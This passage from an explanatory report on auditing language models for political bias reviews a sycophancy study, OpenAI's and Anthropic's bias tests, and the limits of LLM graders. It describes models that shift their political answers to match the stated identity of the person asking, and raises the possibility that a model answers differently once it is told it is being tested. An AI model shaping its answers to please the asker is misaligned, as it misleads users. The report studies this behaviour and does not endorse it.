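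The measurement can also mislead. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models change their political answers to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, 2026). In April 2026 they put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, they counted how often a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

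| Person asking | Questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The models moved eight times as far right for a Republican as they moved left for a Democrat on the researchers' main measure, the same kind of distance between answers that Santurkar and colleagues used. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has less room to move left.

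Törnberg and Schimmel propose that when a prompt doesn't say who is asking, the models respond as if the asker wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. Telling the models that an academic auditor was asking hardly changed their answers.

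The evidence that models adapt to a stated identity is strong, but it is less certain why they ordinarily lean left. A model that leans left for other reasons might also assume that other people want left-leaning answers. Describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as describing the asker as a conservative Republican. So the lean does not seem to depend on the model believing it is talking to an academic. The researchers accept that part of the effect is probably due to some models taking the sentence about being a Republican as an instruction to answer like one.

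An auditor should therefore question both copies of the model while presenting the asker under several political identities, and report the results for each. The two copies could answer similarly when the prompt doesn't describe the asker but differ sharply when it says the asker is conservative or progressive. The auditor should also balance the number of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones in the widely used Political Compass Test, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will score further to the right than it should.

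If the corrector is a language model, the auditor should send it the mirrored pairs with exactly the instructions the company normally uses, because an added sentence about testing for political bias could change its decisions.

### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias in their chatbots. These tests examine finished answers, so they most resemble the last step of the audit, but they don't compare original and corrected labels. A company could correct labels one-sidedly and then fix the visible results with instructions to the finished model.

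OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's own model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is unbiased, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
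- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI wrote the definitions and the reference answers it used to check the grader. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative questions did.

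That last comparison depends on the questions being equally provocative. In one published example about family values, the charged liberal question accuses conservatives of stripping women of their rights, while the charged conservative one asks why so many young women have been "brainwashed" against having children. The first attacks a political group and the second mainly attacks young women, so the two questions are not equivalent. Like Meta's figure for strongly slanted answers, the overall score does not show which political side is favored.

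OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Under this estimate, up to 1% of political answers could be biased if 1% of all answers were political, and up to 10% if only 0.1% were.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is built on paired requests, such as asking for help in defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and then the Republicans'. It uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. These are the shares of pairs it considered even-handed:

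| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's own models did not rank first, which is mildly reassuring about the grader. But Anthropic ran the Claude models with their standing instructions, which include guidance on being even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with none, so the ranking partly reflects the difference in instructions. The score also does not show which party benefited from Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on roughly 80 pairs.

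Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models repeat some of the grading. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. The higher agreement among models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could share the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where the graders differed, most of all over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. Claude's rule seems better, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about the issue's complexity has received less than a user on the other side who gets the argument. Still, the disagreement shows how much a score can depend on the way the grader reads the rules.

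Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with their own grader. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its grading instructions. Auditors can also avoid relying on a developer's grader by asking users, as Andrew Hall and two coauthors did in work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users' perceptions can also be mistaken, but the developer does not control them.

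Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on October 14, 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The outlet, which is run by software, found no statement of how many pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them or how uncertain the figure was. It then ran its own test of 36 mirrored pairs, with a grader from outside Anthropic. The two Claude models it tested were even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure. Repeated trials gave stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, though the outlet retested only one Claude pair.

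Anthropic trains its models to be even-handed and tests them using a closely related definition of even-handedness, so a high score can't show whether the definition itself is slanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Its section on crowd workers says they choose between answers and test the models' safety, and describes standards for their pay and wellbeing. The section does not cover the workers' politics or how often Anthropic overturns their choices, and the federal disclosure rules do not require a vendor to supply either.
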